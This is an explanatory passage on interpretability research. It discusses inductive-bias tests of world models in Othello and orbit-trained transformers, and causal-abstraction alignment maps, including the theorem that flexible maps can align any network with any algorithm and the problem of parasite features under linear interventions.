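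For the board game Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet about 90% of the trained models' top predictions were legal moves. The models seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal, since they treated two different boards more alike when both had the same legal moves. On a much simpler task, tracking a position along a line of five points, training improved both scores for four of the five architectures, but not for the transformer.

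The researchers also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and one made the force depend on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

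Vafa and colleagues use "inductive bias" to mean a property of the whole pre-trained model, considered as a learner of new tasks. In ordinary probing, the model is frozen and the bias belongs to the probe's training, while Immer and colleagues attribute it to a representation and a probe together. Vafa and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the question of how complex a probe should be. It also avoids having to choose how to describe the states. Standard probes give different results for Othello depending on whether the labels are "black" and "white" or "mine" and "the opponent's", whereas the new test depends only on whether two boards are the same.

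The method is also useful in practice, since models that scored better learned three new tasks about the Othello board more successfully. But it requires other choices, including the proposed states, the distribution of labellings and the fine-tuning procedure. A low score does not show that the model ignores the board when it picks a move, because a model could compute the board, use it to find legal moves, and still generalise from 100 random labels in some other way. The test predicts how a model will learn, which is closer to the question Lovering and colleagues asked than to the one amnesic probing addresses.

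### Capacity in causal methods

Other researchers study what a model uses by intervening on its hidden states. One approach, causal abstraction, compares the network with a proposed algorithm. For example, the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm uses one intermediate variable to store whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

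To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers run the network on two sentences. They apply an alignment map to the hidden states, swap the part that supposedly holds the variable between the two runs, reverse the map and let the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Researchers train the alignment map to maximise this score, so, as with a probe, it is unclear how much of the success is due to the map rather than the network.

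Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
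4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

A sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable itself, just as a powerful probe can from a lossless hidden state. Since every output has some hidden state that produces it, the map can then make the network give whichever answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption can fail in theory, because the final layer of a language model may be unable to make some words the most likely. The researchers cite evidence that this seldom happens in practice.

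Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps. With an eight-layer non-linear map, they reached near-perfect agreement on the task with two names for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, both before training began and at every later stage. The model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. They also aligned the algorithm with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task and so violate the fifth assumption.

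Simpler maps were more informative. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect agreement only later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their agreement rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. The capacity a map needed therefore tracked the model's behaviour in this case, which counts in favour of capacity-type measures. Sutter and colleagues say that this pattern intuitively favours linear encoding, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

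One reply is that the theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The researchers largely accept this and describe the constructed map as a form of extreme overfitting. When they tested a learned map on names absent from its training data, agreement was low. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

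Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the approach by making the restriction explicit. On their account, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and the choice of class should depend on the explanation's purpose, especially generalisation and prediction. They note that a rotation of the hidden states was enough to reveal the expected algorithm in a network that compares pairs of objects. They also know of no pre-trained large language model in which a variable of this kind has a non-linear form. This is a reasonable answer to the theorem, which does not apply to restricted maps, but researchers must still decide how much capacity to allow.

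Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove every false result, as the extra gender neuron shows. Suppose a second direction in the same layer controls the verb, with −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". "The man next to the counter" has the values (−1, −0.5) for gender and number, and "the woman next to the counter" has (+1, −0.5). A rotation can define a new direction halfway between the two. Replacing the man's value along that direction with the woman's adds 1 to both of his original values and gives (0, +0.5), so the model continues with "are". The intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although the gender neuron normally affects nothing.

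*Parasite Features* reports that a standard method for finding alignments picks up such false features in pre-trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more expressive than rotations. It concludes that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a feature, even when the map is linear.
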